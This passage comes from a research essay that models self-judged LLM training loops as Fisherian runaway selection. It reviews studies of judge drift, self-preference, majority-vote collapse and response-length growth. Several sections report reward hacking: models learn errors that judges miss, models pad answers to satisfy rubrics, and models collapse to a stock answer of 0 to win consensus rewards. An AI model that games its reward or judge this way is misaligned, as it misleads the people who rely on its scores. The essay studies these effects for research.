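The next model then moved roughly to the average of the kept answers, as if heritability were one. Forecasts of the next value made this way had an average error of 0.081 across 340 rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Forecasts that assumed no change had an average error of 0.128, so the improvement for a single round was moderate.

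The forecast's advantage over assuming no change was much larger over a whole run. Using only first-round measurements, the forecast missed the final value by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 when assuming no change. The forecast's error grew only from 0.100 after one round to 0.130 after four.

The long-range forecast succeeded while holding agreement constant at its first-round value, which suggests that much of the change in these runs needed no shift in the judge's preference. Most of the movement came in the early rounds, after which the trait levelled off. A trait that is a share of answers has to level off eventually, even in a runaway, because the spread shrinks near the top of the scale. The spread can be as large as 0.5 when half the answers choose the gamble, but it is at most 0.3 at 90% and zero at 100%. So although the pattern looks like the settling regime, it does not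 show that bk is below c.

Most of the remaining forecast error came from changes in agreement during a run. In one group of runs that differed only in their random seed, agreement drifted enough to send some runs upwards and others downwards. Similarly, in Lande's model, a population on an unstable line can move in either direction after a chance disturbance. But agreement also depends on which candidates the judge evaluates, so it can drift even when the judge's preference is constant.

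Chance alone could explain much of the scatter among the runs. When the researcher added random noise to the forecasting rule, the simulated runs changed direction about as often as the real ones and ended about as far apart, with a standard deviation of 0.387 compared with 0.370 for the real runs. The simulation slightly overstated the uncertainty, since 89% of the real final values fell within bands meant to hold 80%.

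Some of this noise is unavoidable when a loop judges by small samples. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) models loops that revise an instruction or a program and keep the new version if it scores better on a set of test questions. With n questions, the comparison can only detect differences larger than about √(v/n), where v is the variance per question. If v is 0.1, a hundred questions cannot reliably detect an improvement smaller than about 3 percentage points. The loop will therefore keep some changes that scored better by luck, and later rounds could amplify them if the coupling is strong enough.

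Changing either measurement also changed the outcome, though the researcher tried each intervention only once. In a run whose candidates had become nearly identical, adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the trait began moving again. In another run, the trait had climbed almost to the top of the scale, and switching to a judge that always preferred the less risky answer reversed it.

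The experiment covers two small models and two unusual traits, in short runs of fine-tuning on selected answers. Its results support the equation for the trait more than the one for the preference. It did not measure k, and at least some runs used a frozen judge, which makes k zero by construction.

### Where training differs from mating

Training involves no mating and no recombination, the reshuffling of genes between paired chromosomes. The result that rules out runaway under weak selection does not apply to k, because it relies on the covariance B depending on how choosy the hens are. The limit on the coupling in birds does not apply either, because it follows from the rule that a genetic correlation cannot exceed one. In training, the coupling could be large from the first round, or absent throughout.

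If a model's writing and judging are coupled, the coupling could come from the weights they share. The nearest biological parallel is a gene that affects both a trait and the preference for it. *The Effects on Parapatric Divergence of Linkage between Preference and Trait Loci* considers it unlikely that every gene behind a trait and a preference would affect both unless some mechanism forces the two together. One such mechanism is self-reference, in which an animal compares potential mates with itself, so any gene that changes its own trait also changes its preference.

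A language model resembles this case because it writes and judges with the same weights. But writing and judging are different tasks, so k could still be zero or negative.

Fu and colleagues develop a theory of a stricter kind of self-reference, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. The model is therefore rewarded most for answers it was already likely to write. They prove that repeated rounds bring the model to a stable state and that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially. They say this fits experiments in which performance improved quickly and then reached a plateau.

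Positive feedback drives the model to the stable state described in the theorem, so the theorem does not rule out runaway. Solving the update exactly, without sampling error, shows that each round multiplies the logarithm of the odds between any two answers by a constant greater than one. If that constant is two, odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1 after one round and 16 to 1 after the next. The process ends because a probability cannot exceed one. By then the model almost always gives its most probable answer, which meets the theorem's criterion for success whether or not the answer is good.

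The effect on a trait such as length could still be small. If answer lengths follow a bell curve and the model rewards typical lengths most, the length it rewards most equals its current average. The coupling is then one, but the pull of choice, b·(y − z), is zero, so lengths become less varied while their average does not change. Fu and colleagues' proof does not cover a judge that follows a marking scheme, which could behave quite differently.

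Kidd raised another difference between training and selection. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts one set of weights and has no population, whereas selection changes the mix of many animals. For a trait of the answers, the population is the set of answers a model might give, and Soubki and colleagues' equation applies to it directly. Frank shows more generally that the same mathematical form describes changes to a single set of weights, with the slope of performance taking the place of selection. The equation for the trait can therefore safely be used here, but the equation for the preference still depends on k.

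Lande also assumed that new mutations replace the variation that selection removes, but training has no such guarantee. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, built a system with only 4,096 possible outputs so that every quantity could be calculated exactly. The generator and the judge were small networks with no shared weights, but the judge kept training on the generator's outputs, so the coupling could come through the data. Output quality rose sharply at first, then almost stopped improving in most runs. By the third round, the generator was producing nearly the same output every time. In the translated model, g had fallen almost to zero, which stops growth whatever the values of b, k and c.

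The judge's scores in Sarr's experiment rose throughout. The Price equation separates two reasons for such a rise. The generator may shift towards outputs that the old judge already scored highly, or the new judge may give higher scores to the same outputs. With a fixed judge, only the first can happen, but when a model judges itself, a rising score does not show whether the outputs or the judge's standard changed.

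Training also runs for few rounds. If the push grows by a factor of 1.05 per round, it takes about 14 rounds to double, and Yuan and colleagues ran only two rounds of DPO. But a single round may move a model much further than one generation moves a population. If g were 10 instead of 1, a coupling of 0.3 would give a factor of 1.5, and the push would more than double in two rounds. Large steps would also make the trait settle faster, and with a strong enough penalty it would overshoot its resting point and swing back.

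Finally, developers can stop the process, change the reward or replace the judge. In Sarr's experiment, updating the judge only once for every ten generator updates raised final quality from 1.59 to 1.91, while freezing the judge raised it only to 1.61. But developers have to notice a trait and find its cause before they can act, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT to offer an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for that style happened to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to answers with the instructions. OpenAI attributes this to habits spreading within the model and to later training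 on the model's own outputs.

OpenAI calls this a feedback loop but does not report any change in how strongly the reward favored goblins. The habit could spread and grow even if that preference stayed constant, so the case is not evidence of runaway exaggeration. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By the time it found the cause, its next model, GPT-5.5, had already started training, and employees who tested that model noticed the goblins immediately.

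## Does the judge's preference change with the model's own output?

Runaway exaggeration requires the judge to favour a feature more strongly as the generator's answers show more of it. Training a model to write seems to change how it judges, and a judge that keeps training alongside the generator can go badly wrong. Several groups have measured how judges change during training, but most of the measured changes are in accuracy, leniency or sensitivity to the order of the answers. There is little evidence that a judge's preference for longer answers grows as its own answers get longer.

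### Judging accuracy over rounds of self-rewarding

Yuan and colleagues tested the judge from each round on answers that people had ranked and that were not in the training data. The table gives their five measures, including two correlations between the judge's ranking and the human one. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
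|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs put in the human order | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Prompts with the whole ranking the same | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |
| Answers scored 5 that people ranked highest | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

Neither M2 nor M3 trained on new examples of judging, so the gains presumably came from training on answers. The test set has only 541 examples, so the agreement on pairs has a sampling error of one to two points, about the size of each round's gain. The drop in the last measure could also be chance.

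If the gains are real, they show that practice at writing changes how a model judges, which must be true if the two are coupled through shared weights. They don't show that the judge came to prefer a style. Human rankings may themselves favour length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) notes that people and models both tend to prefer longer answers.

Suppose a judge guesses on 20 of every 100 pairs and agrees with people on 10 of those 20. If it starts picking the longer answer in those pairs, and people preferred the longer answer in 12 of them, its agreement rises by two percentage points. That is as large as the gain in either round, though the judge has learned only to favour length. Agreement could also rise because a judge has stopped overvaluing length, so even the sign of k for length is unknown.

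A later experiment with the same method did not reproduce the steady improvement. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, ran four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and compared its verdicts with GPT-4's on 170 pairs of answers. Agreement was 51.5% before the first round and 56.5%, 52.7%, 55.7% and 53.0% after the four successive rounds.

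### Training the judge as well as the writer

That run was the baseline for meta-rewarding, a method that trains the judging directly. One model writes seven answers to each prompt and scores each answer eleven times. It then acts as a "meta-judge", comparing pairs of its own verdicts on the answer whose scores varied most and picking the more accurate verdict in each pair. It makes every comparison in both orders. The first two rounds of DPO trained the model on pairs of answers and pairs of verdicts together, and the next two used only pairs of answers.

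Wu and colleagues also had versions of the judge from different stages score answers written by the original Llama model. Although the writer stayed the same, the average score rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7 in two rounds. When two verdicts gave different scores, the meta-judge picked the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Its bias towards one position in the comparison also grew, from 44% to 68%.

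Of these experiments on text, this one comes closest to Fisher's loop, though the trait is a feature of the verdicts rather than the answers. The trait is the score the judge gives, the preference is the meta-judge's tendency to favor high scores, and both increased. The preference rose from about 0.5 to 3.7 in log-odds, the scale on which DPO works. But two rounds are too few to show whether the growth was speeding up, scores cannot go above 5, and there was no parallel run with a frozen meta-judge.

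Raising every answer's score does not make answers more exaggerated. If two answers used to score 3 and 4 and now score 4 and 5, the same one wins and DPO trains on the same pair. But once scores crowd together near the maximum, the judge has trouble telling answers apart, as Wu and colleagues observed. In the training model, this lowers b, the push from each unit of preference, which slows the growth of any trait in the answers.

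The experiment cannot show what a judge's preference for longer answers would have led to, because Wu and colleagues deliberately counteracted it. They treated answers with scores near the top as equally good and chose the shortest as the preferred answer. They chose the longest answer with a score near the bottom as the rejected one. A parameter ρ sets how near the top or bottom a score must be. If scores run from 3.8 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.4, the preferred answer is the shortest with a score of at least 4.4, and the rejected one is the longest with a score of at most 4.2. Setting ρ to 0 selects both answers by score alone.

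With this control switched off in the fourth round, average length rose by 148 characters in the meta-rewarded model, from 2,064 to 2,212, and by 96 in the baseline whose judge had no direct training. The difference could arise because the meta-rewarded model's judge had come to favour length more strongly, or because its candidate answers were more varied. The researchers report only one run of each model.

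### Judges and familiar text

Many studies have asked whether a model favours its own answers when it acts as judge, a tendency known as self-preference. If it does, its standard should shift as its writing changes. This would lead to runaway exaggeration only if the judge gave higher scores to answers that have more of the model's distinctive traits than its own answers typically do. A judge that scores answers of its own typical length highest, for example, does not push the average length up.

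Early results pointed to strong self-preference. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could recognise their own outputs and favoured them, and that fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) offered a simpler explanation. Judges gave higher marks to text with low perplexity, meaning text they could easily predict, whoever had written it. A model can usually predict its own text easily, so self-preference could just be a preference for predictable text.

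Familiarity does not seem to fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared answers that were all highly predictable to the judge and still found self-preference, clearly on a coding test and barely on a medical one. It was stronger for longer answers on both tests. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that self-preference rose with answer length on one set of questions and fell with it on another.

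Much of the apparent self-preference may be justified, because a model that writes better answers than its rivals should rate them higher. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by subtracting the verdicts of three other strong models. On this measure, Llama-3.1-8B picked its own answers 25.6 points too often before post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, and only 0.2 points too often afterwards. Style accounted for much of the bias. In a comparison with the 70B model from the same family, the 8B model's excess before post-training fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points when another model rewrote both sets of answers in one style.

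*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers of nearly equal quality. Of 20 judges in that study, eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down, according to the summary in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026).

Żatuchin analyzed 21,828 choices by five models between descriptions written by people and by models. Every model picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time. Yet the models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). Żatuchin runs a company whose business depends partly on whether models have the same taste, but the data come from other researchers. A shared taste for model-written text can make a generator's style more exaggerated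 under any of these judges, including one that never changes.

These studies all measure a judge at one moment or compare finished models, so they don't track whether a judge's preference changes along with the model's own output. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) comes closer. It tested two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at three stages: before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. At each stage the model wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories.

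Training made the writing more predictable. Measured by a model from the other family, the trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. But no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, so the coupling was close to zero even though predictability had changed a lot.

The trained judges were, however, more swayed by length, as they were by the order in which the stories appeared. But these models went through ordinary post-training and did not learn from their own verdicts, so their new sensitivity to length could come directly from the training data rather than from changes in the length of their own stories.

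### When the model's own consensus is the reward

The clearest feedback appears in a type of training with no judge in the usual sense. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each maths problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was the most common of the 32, and 0 otherwise. This reward is a sensible stand-in for correctness at first, since the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

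On two of three training sets, the model's accuracy on separate tests roughly matched that of a model trained with the correct answers. On the third, a harder collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy rose until about 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to respond to every problem with nearly random text followed by the same answer, so its solutions agreed almost perfectly. Training on the easier MATH problems led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

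*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model at step 846. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams were needed but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. Both answers earned full reward because all the other answers were also 0.

Training here rewards whichever answer the model gives most often, so the standard changes with the model's output. The reward makes that answer more common still, while an answer that is only slightly less common gets no reward and becomes rarer. A small chance difference can therefore decide which answer comes to dominate, much as chance can decide the direction of evolution when the line of equilibria in Lande's model is unstable. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training drives the probability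 of the model's most likely answer to one, whether or not that answer is correct.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model against fixed labels, using the original model's most common answers. Training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy. With fixed labels, a stock answer of 0 is rewarded only where 0 was the original majority answer, so this kind of collapse depends on the labels changing as the model changes.

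*Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after collapse and found that rewarding confidence also damaged coding and general knowledge, because the model's probability had concentrated on a few tokens. Majority voting left those abilities almost intact, because the damage was mainly to the final answer.

These experiments show that a self-reinforcing loop can arise in language models when the standard for judging outputs changes with the model's own output. They give little reason to expect such a loop for length, because counting matching answers involves no judgment of style.

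### Frozen and updated judges in the same loop

A judge's scores can rise without any change in the judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports that models trained on their own verdicts about school maths problems raised their pass rate from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted wrong answers, and a panel of judges from three families accepted 55% of them even though all three had to agree. Those judges were not used in the training, so the models had probably learned to make errors that judges in general tend to miss.

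Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, call this "exploiting the judge" and distinguish it from "rewriting the judge", where training changes how the judge scores. Running the same loop twice, once with a frozen judge and once with a judge that updates, separates the two. The table shows four such comparisons. The win rate is against the model before training, and GenEval tests whether pictures contain what the prompt describes.

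| | Measure | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Training on DAPO maths problems | stable | collapsed |
| Stranges and Yang | Win rate | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| Chen and Pan | Judge's accuracy on fixed pairs, at the end | 0.812 | 0.630 |
| Chen and Pan | Change in GenEval score, in points | −7.6 | −9.4 |
| *Prism* | Illustrated answers with no picture, at the end | 0% | 70.6% |

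*What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) reports the only one of these comparisons in which a language model judged ordinary written answers. The judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, described what each answer lacked, and the answer's score was its similarity to that description. The difference of 0.7 points between the two judges is well within chance for 1,000 test prompts. The loop had barely changed the generator anyway, since training on random verdicts gave a win rate of 49.9%, so a judge that shares the generator's weights would be expected to change little.

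Chen and Pan's experiment is the most informative about the judge, though it concerns pictures. They trained a model that both draws and interprets images, rewarding it for pictures that it judged to fit the prompt. Before training, they prepared pairs of good and bad images for the same prompts, in the model's internal format, and had the judge score them again at every stage. The accuracy in the table is the chance that the judge ranks a good image above a bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. The frozen judge could not change, but the updated one lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. No reward trained the judge directly, so the decline was a side effect of training the generator.

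Most of the damage to the pictures occurred even when the judge was frozen. The GenEval score fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge, about four-fifths of the fall with the updated one. Updating the judge did make matters worse. In all five runs with an updated judge, the gap between the model's own scores and those of three outside judges grew larger than in any run with a frozen judge. But the accuracy figure cannot show whether the updated judge was drifting towards guessing or developing a stronger preference for some feature.

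A frozen judge also goes out of date as the generator changes. The correlation between its scores and those of the outside judges fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan tried refreshing the judge on new pictures with its own labels. The correlation recovered briefly after each refresh, but its peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

The model in *Prism* (2026) writes answers that alternate text and pictures, and the judge checks the text and the pictures separately. With a frozen judge, the share of answers that passed both checks rose gradually from 49% to 59%. With a judge that trained along with the generator, the share rose from 51% to 87% in about half the time. It then fell to 46%, and the run ended early. By then the judge was passing every text, but most answers contained no picture. The steep rise suggests that the judge grew more lenient, but nobody had it score a fixed set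 of answers, so better answers may account for part of the rise.

Updating a judge can make it more accurate. *J-Zero* (2026) adapts the judge to the latest generator in every round, and the judge's accuracy on an outside test rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. The biggest gain, 3.7 points, was on open-ended chat. As with Yuan and colleagues' results, the higher accuracy does not establish how strongly the judge prefers longer answers.

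### The measurement that would settle the matter

None of these experiments measured how a judge's preference for longer answers changes as the language model trains on its own verdicts. Measuring this would require a fixed set of answer pairs in which both answers are equally good but differ in length. The model would judge each pair in both orders before and after every round, because order alone typically decided about 40% of verdicts in the runs Żatuchin could check.

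The preference y can be calculated directly from the judge's choices. Suppose the judge's chance of choosing the longer answer is σ(y·d), where d is the difference in length in hundreds of words. If the judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time when it has 100 extra words, y is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose that after one round the share is 65%, so y is about 0.62, and that the generator's answers have become 100 words longer. The coupling k is then about 0.21 per hundred words. A thousand pairs would be just about enough to detect this, since the chance error in the difference between the two shares would be around two percentage points.

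*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found a drift in human judges by examining their votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of votes for "both are bad" rose significantly for 17 of 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.4 points a month. Anyone tracking one model at a time would have concluded that the models were getting worse, but subtracting the drift seen on the other models' pairs reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month.

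Finding pairs of equal quality is harder. Yang and colleagues had two strong models score every answer out of ten and treated scores within 0.25 of each other as equal. People agreed with about 80% of these classifications on deliberately difficult cases. But if the scoring models favour length, the longer answer in an "equal" pair will be slightly worse. This would distort y itself much more than its change between rounds, because every round uses the same pairs.

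Another option is to use questions with known answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes tests with short and long versions of a correct answer to the same question. Every reward model tested had a length bias, but some whose developers had tried to remove the usual bias towards long answers now favoured short ones, even when they were wrong, so y can start out negative. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) subtracts the human preference for longer answers from the judge's and looks separately at pairs that people called a tie.

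Any further training might make a judge more sensitive to length, so even a clear rise in y would not prove that the longer answers caused it. Training several copies of one model would help separate the effect of longer answers from the effect of further training. Some copies would learn from pairs in which the longer answer wins, some from pairs in which the shorter one wins, and some from pairs of equal length, with everything else as similar as possible. Each copy's change in preference is then plotted against the change in its answers' length, and the slope of the line through the points is k. The copies take the place of the fathers in Mead and Arnold's method for estimating B/G.

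## Growth in response length over rounds of training

Nobody has measured the coupling for length, but many researchers have tracked length itself, which can more than double in two rounds of self-judged training. These measurements can show whether growth speeds up, but not whether a change in the judge is the cause.

### Two increments in self-rewarding

Yuan and colleagues had each of their models answer the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. M1's answers averaged 1,092 characters, M2's 1,552 and M3's 2,552. The win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%.

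The first round of DPO added 460 characters to response length and the second added 1,000, or 2.17 times as many. In the model of training, a ratio above one means runaway growth and a ratio below one means that growth settles. The measured ratio is far above one, but part of it may be due to the second round having 75% more training pairs.

| | M1 to M2 | M2 to M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Characters added | 460 | 1,000 |
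| Training pairs | 3,964 | 6,942 |
| Characters added per thousand pairs | 116 | 144 |
| Percentage growth per thousand pairs | 9.3% | 7.4% |

Growth per pair rose by about a quarter in characters but fell by about a fifth in percentage terms. It is unclear which unit is right, because a judge's preference for the longer answer might depend on how many extra characters it has or on how many times longer it is.

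The number of pairs is also only a rough measure of the amount of training, because each round's stopping point depended on Claude 2's comparisons. Three lengths from a single run give just one ratio between increments, which could easily be due to chance.

### Faster growth under a fixed judge

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports three rounds of DPO on openchat-3.5-0106, a 7-billion-parameter model. The first round used existing answers from Nectar, a public collection. In the next two, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a fixed reward model, Starling-RM-34B, picked the better one.

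The original model's answers averaged 1,376 characters on AlpacaEval, and the first round raised this to 2,058. Two more rounds brought it to about 5,600, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's answers. Those two rounds added an average of about 1,770 characters each, 2.6 times as many as the first. The comparison between rounds is imperfect because the source of the pairs changed, just as the number of pairs changed for Yuan and colleagues. Even so, based on length alone, the growth looks at least as much like a runaway as the growth Yuan and colleagues found, although this judge's preference could not change.

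Growth can speed up under a fixed judge because longer answers may also vary more in length. In the earlier example of the Price equation, with answers of 100 and 300 words, one round moved the average by 20 words. If the two answers were 200 and 600 words long, the variance would be four times as large, at 40,000, and the same slope of 0.002 per word would move the average by 80 words with no change in the judge. Lande's model excludes this effect by holding the variance constant. Accelerating growth is therefore evidence of coupling only if the spread of lengths has stayed about the same.

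Liu and colleagues also repeated the second and third rounds with a length penalty. They added a term to the DPO formula, which became

−log σ( β·m + α·d )

Here m is the bracketed expression in the ordinary DPO formula, d is how many tokens longer the preferred answer is than the rejected one, and α is 0.02. At the start of a round, m is zero. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, the new term adds 2, so the formula treats the pair as mostly learned. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the term subtracts 2, and the pair affects the generator about seven times as strongly as in the first case. With this penalty, the average length was 1,938 characters after the second round and 2,045 after the third.

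*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) examined wordiness after DPO on human preference data in which the preferred answers were only slightly longer, so wordiness can arise without a strong initial preference for length. *AIPO* (2024) split a fixed amount of training data into more rounds, which improved performance but made the problem of excessive length worse.

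### Longer runs and newer measurements

Recent experiments often use reinforcement learning, which updates the model hundreds of times in small steps, so researchers can measure length at many more points. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. The reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question, with points assigned to each criterion. A fixed judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, decided which criteria each answer met.

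They then measured the model's answers to HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

| Training step | Average length in characters | Added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,067 | |
| 125 | 2,859 | 792 |
| 225 | 3,126 | 267 |
| 325 | 3,339 | 213 |
| 425 | 3,470 | 131 |

The slowdown is clear throughout, although the first interval is slightly longer than the others. The training model predicts this pattern for a fixed judge when something pulls the trait back, but a shrinking variety of answers would produce the same pattern. Length grew much more on questions like those used in training, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

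In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of whether a changing judge makes responses lengthen faster. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 HealthBench questions, each with 11 criteria on average. In one version, the original Qwen3-32B judged every answer. In the other, the model being trained judged its own answers, so the judge changed with every update. Neither version penalized the model for drifting away from the original.

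Answers grew longer in both versions until they reached the limit of 6,144 tokens within 700 to 800 steps, with the self-judged model reaching it sooner. A positive coupling would produce this difference, but so could ordinary variation between runs. Further acceleration in the self-judged version would be the most important evidence, but the limit made it impossible to observe.

Ye and colleagues also tested how well the self-judging model agreed with physicians about whether an answer met a criterion. Agreement changed in step with answer length, and they call the result a "virtuous cycle". As with Yuan and colleagues' judge, though, a gain in accuracy does not show that the judge's preference for length grew stronger. If longer answers do meet more of the criteria, a more accurate judge could also speed up the growth in length without any bias. That would resemble the early stage of Fisher's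 process, when the trait is still useful.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), the scoring criteria changed during training. Average response length grew without limit and became increasingly unstable unless training included a length penalty, which kept it within a narrow band. Under standard training with a reward for the final answer, length fell almost to zero. Changing criteria and rapidly growing length are what a runaway would look like, but the comparison did not include training with fixed criteria, which might have produced similar growth.

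Self-judged training does not always make answers longer. Zhou trained Gemma-3-12B on its own verdicts about maths answers in five runs that differed only in random seed. In three runs, the share of answers cut off at the 2,048-token limit rose from 14% to 40–44%, and the judge's pass rate also rose, while accuracy stayed about the same. In the other two, neither the share of cut-off answers nor the pass rate rose nearly as much. With Qwen3 models, the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average. These models wrote in a format that suppressed their reasoning, which left less room to add length.

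Developers of self-judged methods now often limit response length from the start, so there are few records of it growing freely over many rounds. With the length control in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, average length stayed between 1,940 and 2,064 characters through four rounds, whether or not the judge was trained directly. *SERL* (2025), another self-judged method, also controls length, by giving shorter winning answers a larger reward.

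### How much of the extra length is useful

Growth in length is not necessarily exaggeration if the longer answers are better. Win rates alone cannot show whether they are, because the benchmark judge may favour length just as the training judge does. A length-controlled win rate is meant to remove that effect. As *SP^2DPO* (2026) explains, the method fits a logistic regression to the benchmark judge's verdicts, with separate terms for quality and for the difference in length. It then sets the difference in length to zero and calculates how often the model would have won.

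Suppose the fitted log-odds of winning are 0.2 + 0.3d, where d is the difference in length between the model's answer and the reference, in hundreds of words. When the model's answer is 200 words longer, the log-odds are 0.8, a win rate of 69%. Setting d to zero corrects for length and gives log-odds of 0.2, a win rate of 55%. This correction may also remove deserved credit, because some longer answers may have won by including something useful.

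The next table gives both win rates for three experiments. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with a fixed reward model. The second pair of rows from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* compares its self-judged baseline with and without length control in the last round.

| | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
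| Liu and colleagues, round 3, no penalty | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| The same, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, round 4, no control | 2,063 | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| The same, with control | 2,005 | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, before training | 3,147 | 69.4% | 59.4% |
| The same, after training | 2,003 | 79.9% | 80.9% |

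Liu and colleagues' text gives the length-controlled win rate without a penalty as 12%, but their results table gives 45.5%. The 12 is evidently the gap between the raw and length-controlled rates. The gap was larger in *MaPPO* (2025), where repeated rounds of ordinary DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a raw win rate of 57.0% and a length-controlled rate of 33.8%.

Much of the growth in Liu and colleagues' unpenalized model seems to have been exaggeration. They report that its longest answers contained meaningless repetition and needlessly complicated reasoning. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests, the model won 18.1% of comparisons after three rounds of training, while a model trained with ordinary DPO on the first set of pairs won 22.1%. Still, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from about 30% to 45.5% over the extra rounds, so the answers probably improved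 in some ways as they got longer.

Yuan and colleagues reported raw win rates, which rose 5.4 percentage points in the first round as responses grew by 460 characters, and 5.1 points in the second as they grew by 1,000. The gain per hundred characters therefore fell from about 1.2 points to 0.5. The drop could mean that the second round added more padding, or that improvements unrelated to length slowed.

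Three of the researchers on Yuan and colleagues' team also compared responses to 50 prompts by hand, without knowing which model had written each one, and the majority decided. Later models beat a baseline trained only on human-written answers by a larger margin than earlier ones did. This supports the claim that the answers improved, but people also tend to prefer longer answers, and the test did not control for length. Yuan and colleagues note that the increase in length may have contributed to the results.

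Mahmoud and colleagues used three leading models to compare the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. The three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubrics, but chose the original, shorter answers on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality. About 90% of the points in the rubrics were for including something, so longer answers had more chances to score. The fixed judge applied these criteria fairly accurately, which suggests that much of the problem lay in the criteria.

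Longer answers can be better overall but less clear. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 scored the original model at 0.147 on a difficult part of HealthBench, the version trained with a fixed judge at 0.446, and the best self-judged version at 0.500. The answers became more complete and more attentive to context, but less concise and less readable. The self-judged model's score kept rising after its answers had reached the length limit, so extra length cannot explain the whole improvement.

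Shortening answers does not necessarily make them better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training on rubrics made answers less appropriate to the question, and that a variant with 42% shorter answers did no better on this measure. The extra length was a side effect of training the model to satisfy a list of criteria. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, however, answers became a third shorter while both win rates rose, so training against a learned reward model can shorten answers, at least when the starting model is already wordy.

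### Longer reasoning and the training formula

Some models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, and developers often reward them only when that answer is correct. Responses can then grow longer even if no judge favours length, because longer reasoning sometimes solves harder problems. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning became steadily longer during training as it solved problems more accurately.

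Responses do not always get longer during training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response length of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B fell when they were trained with rewards for correct answers. One possible reason is that shorter reasoning is more likely to finish within the token limit.

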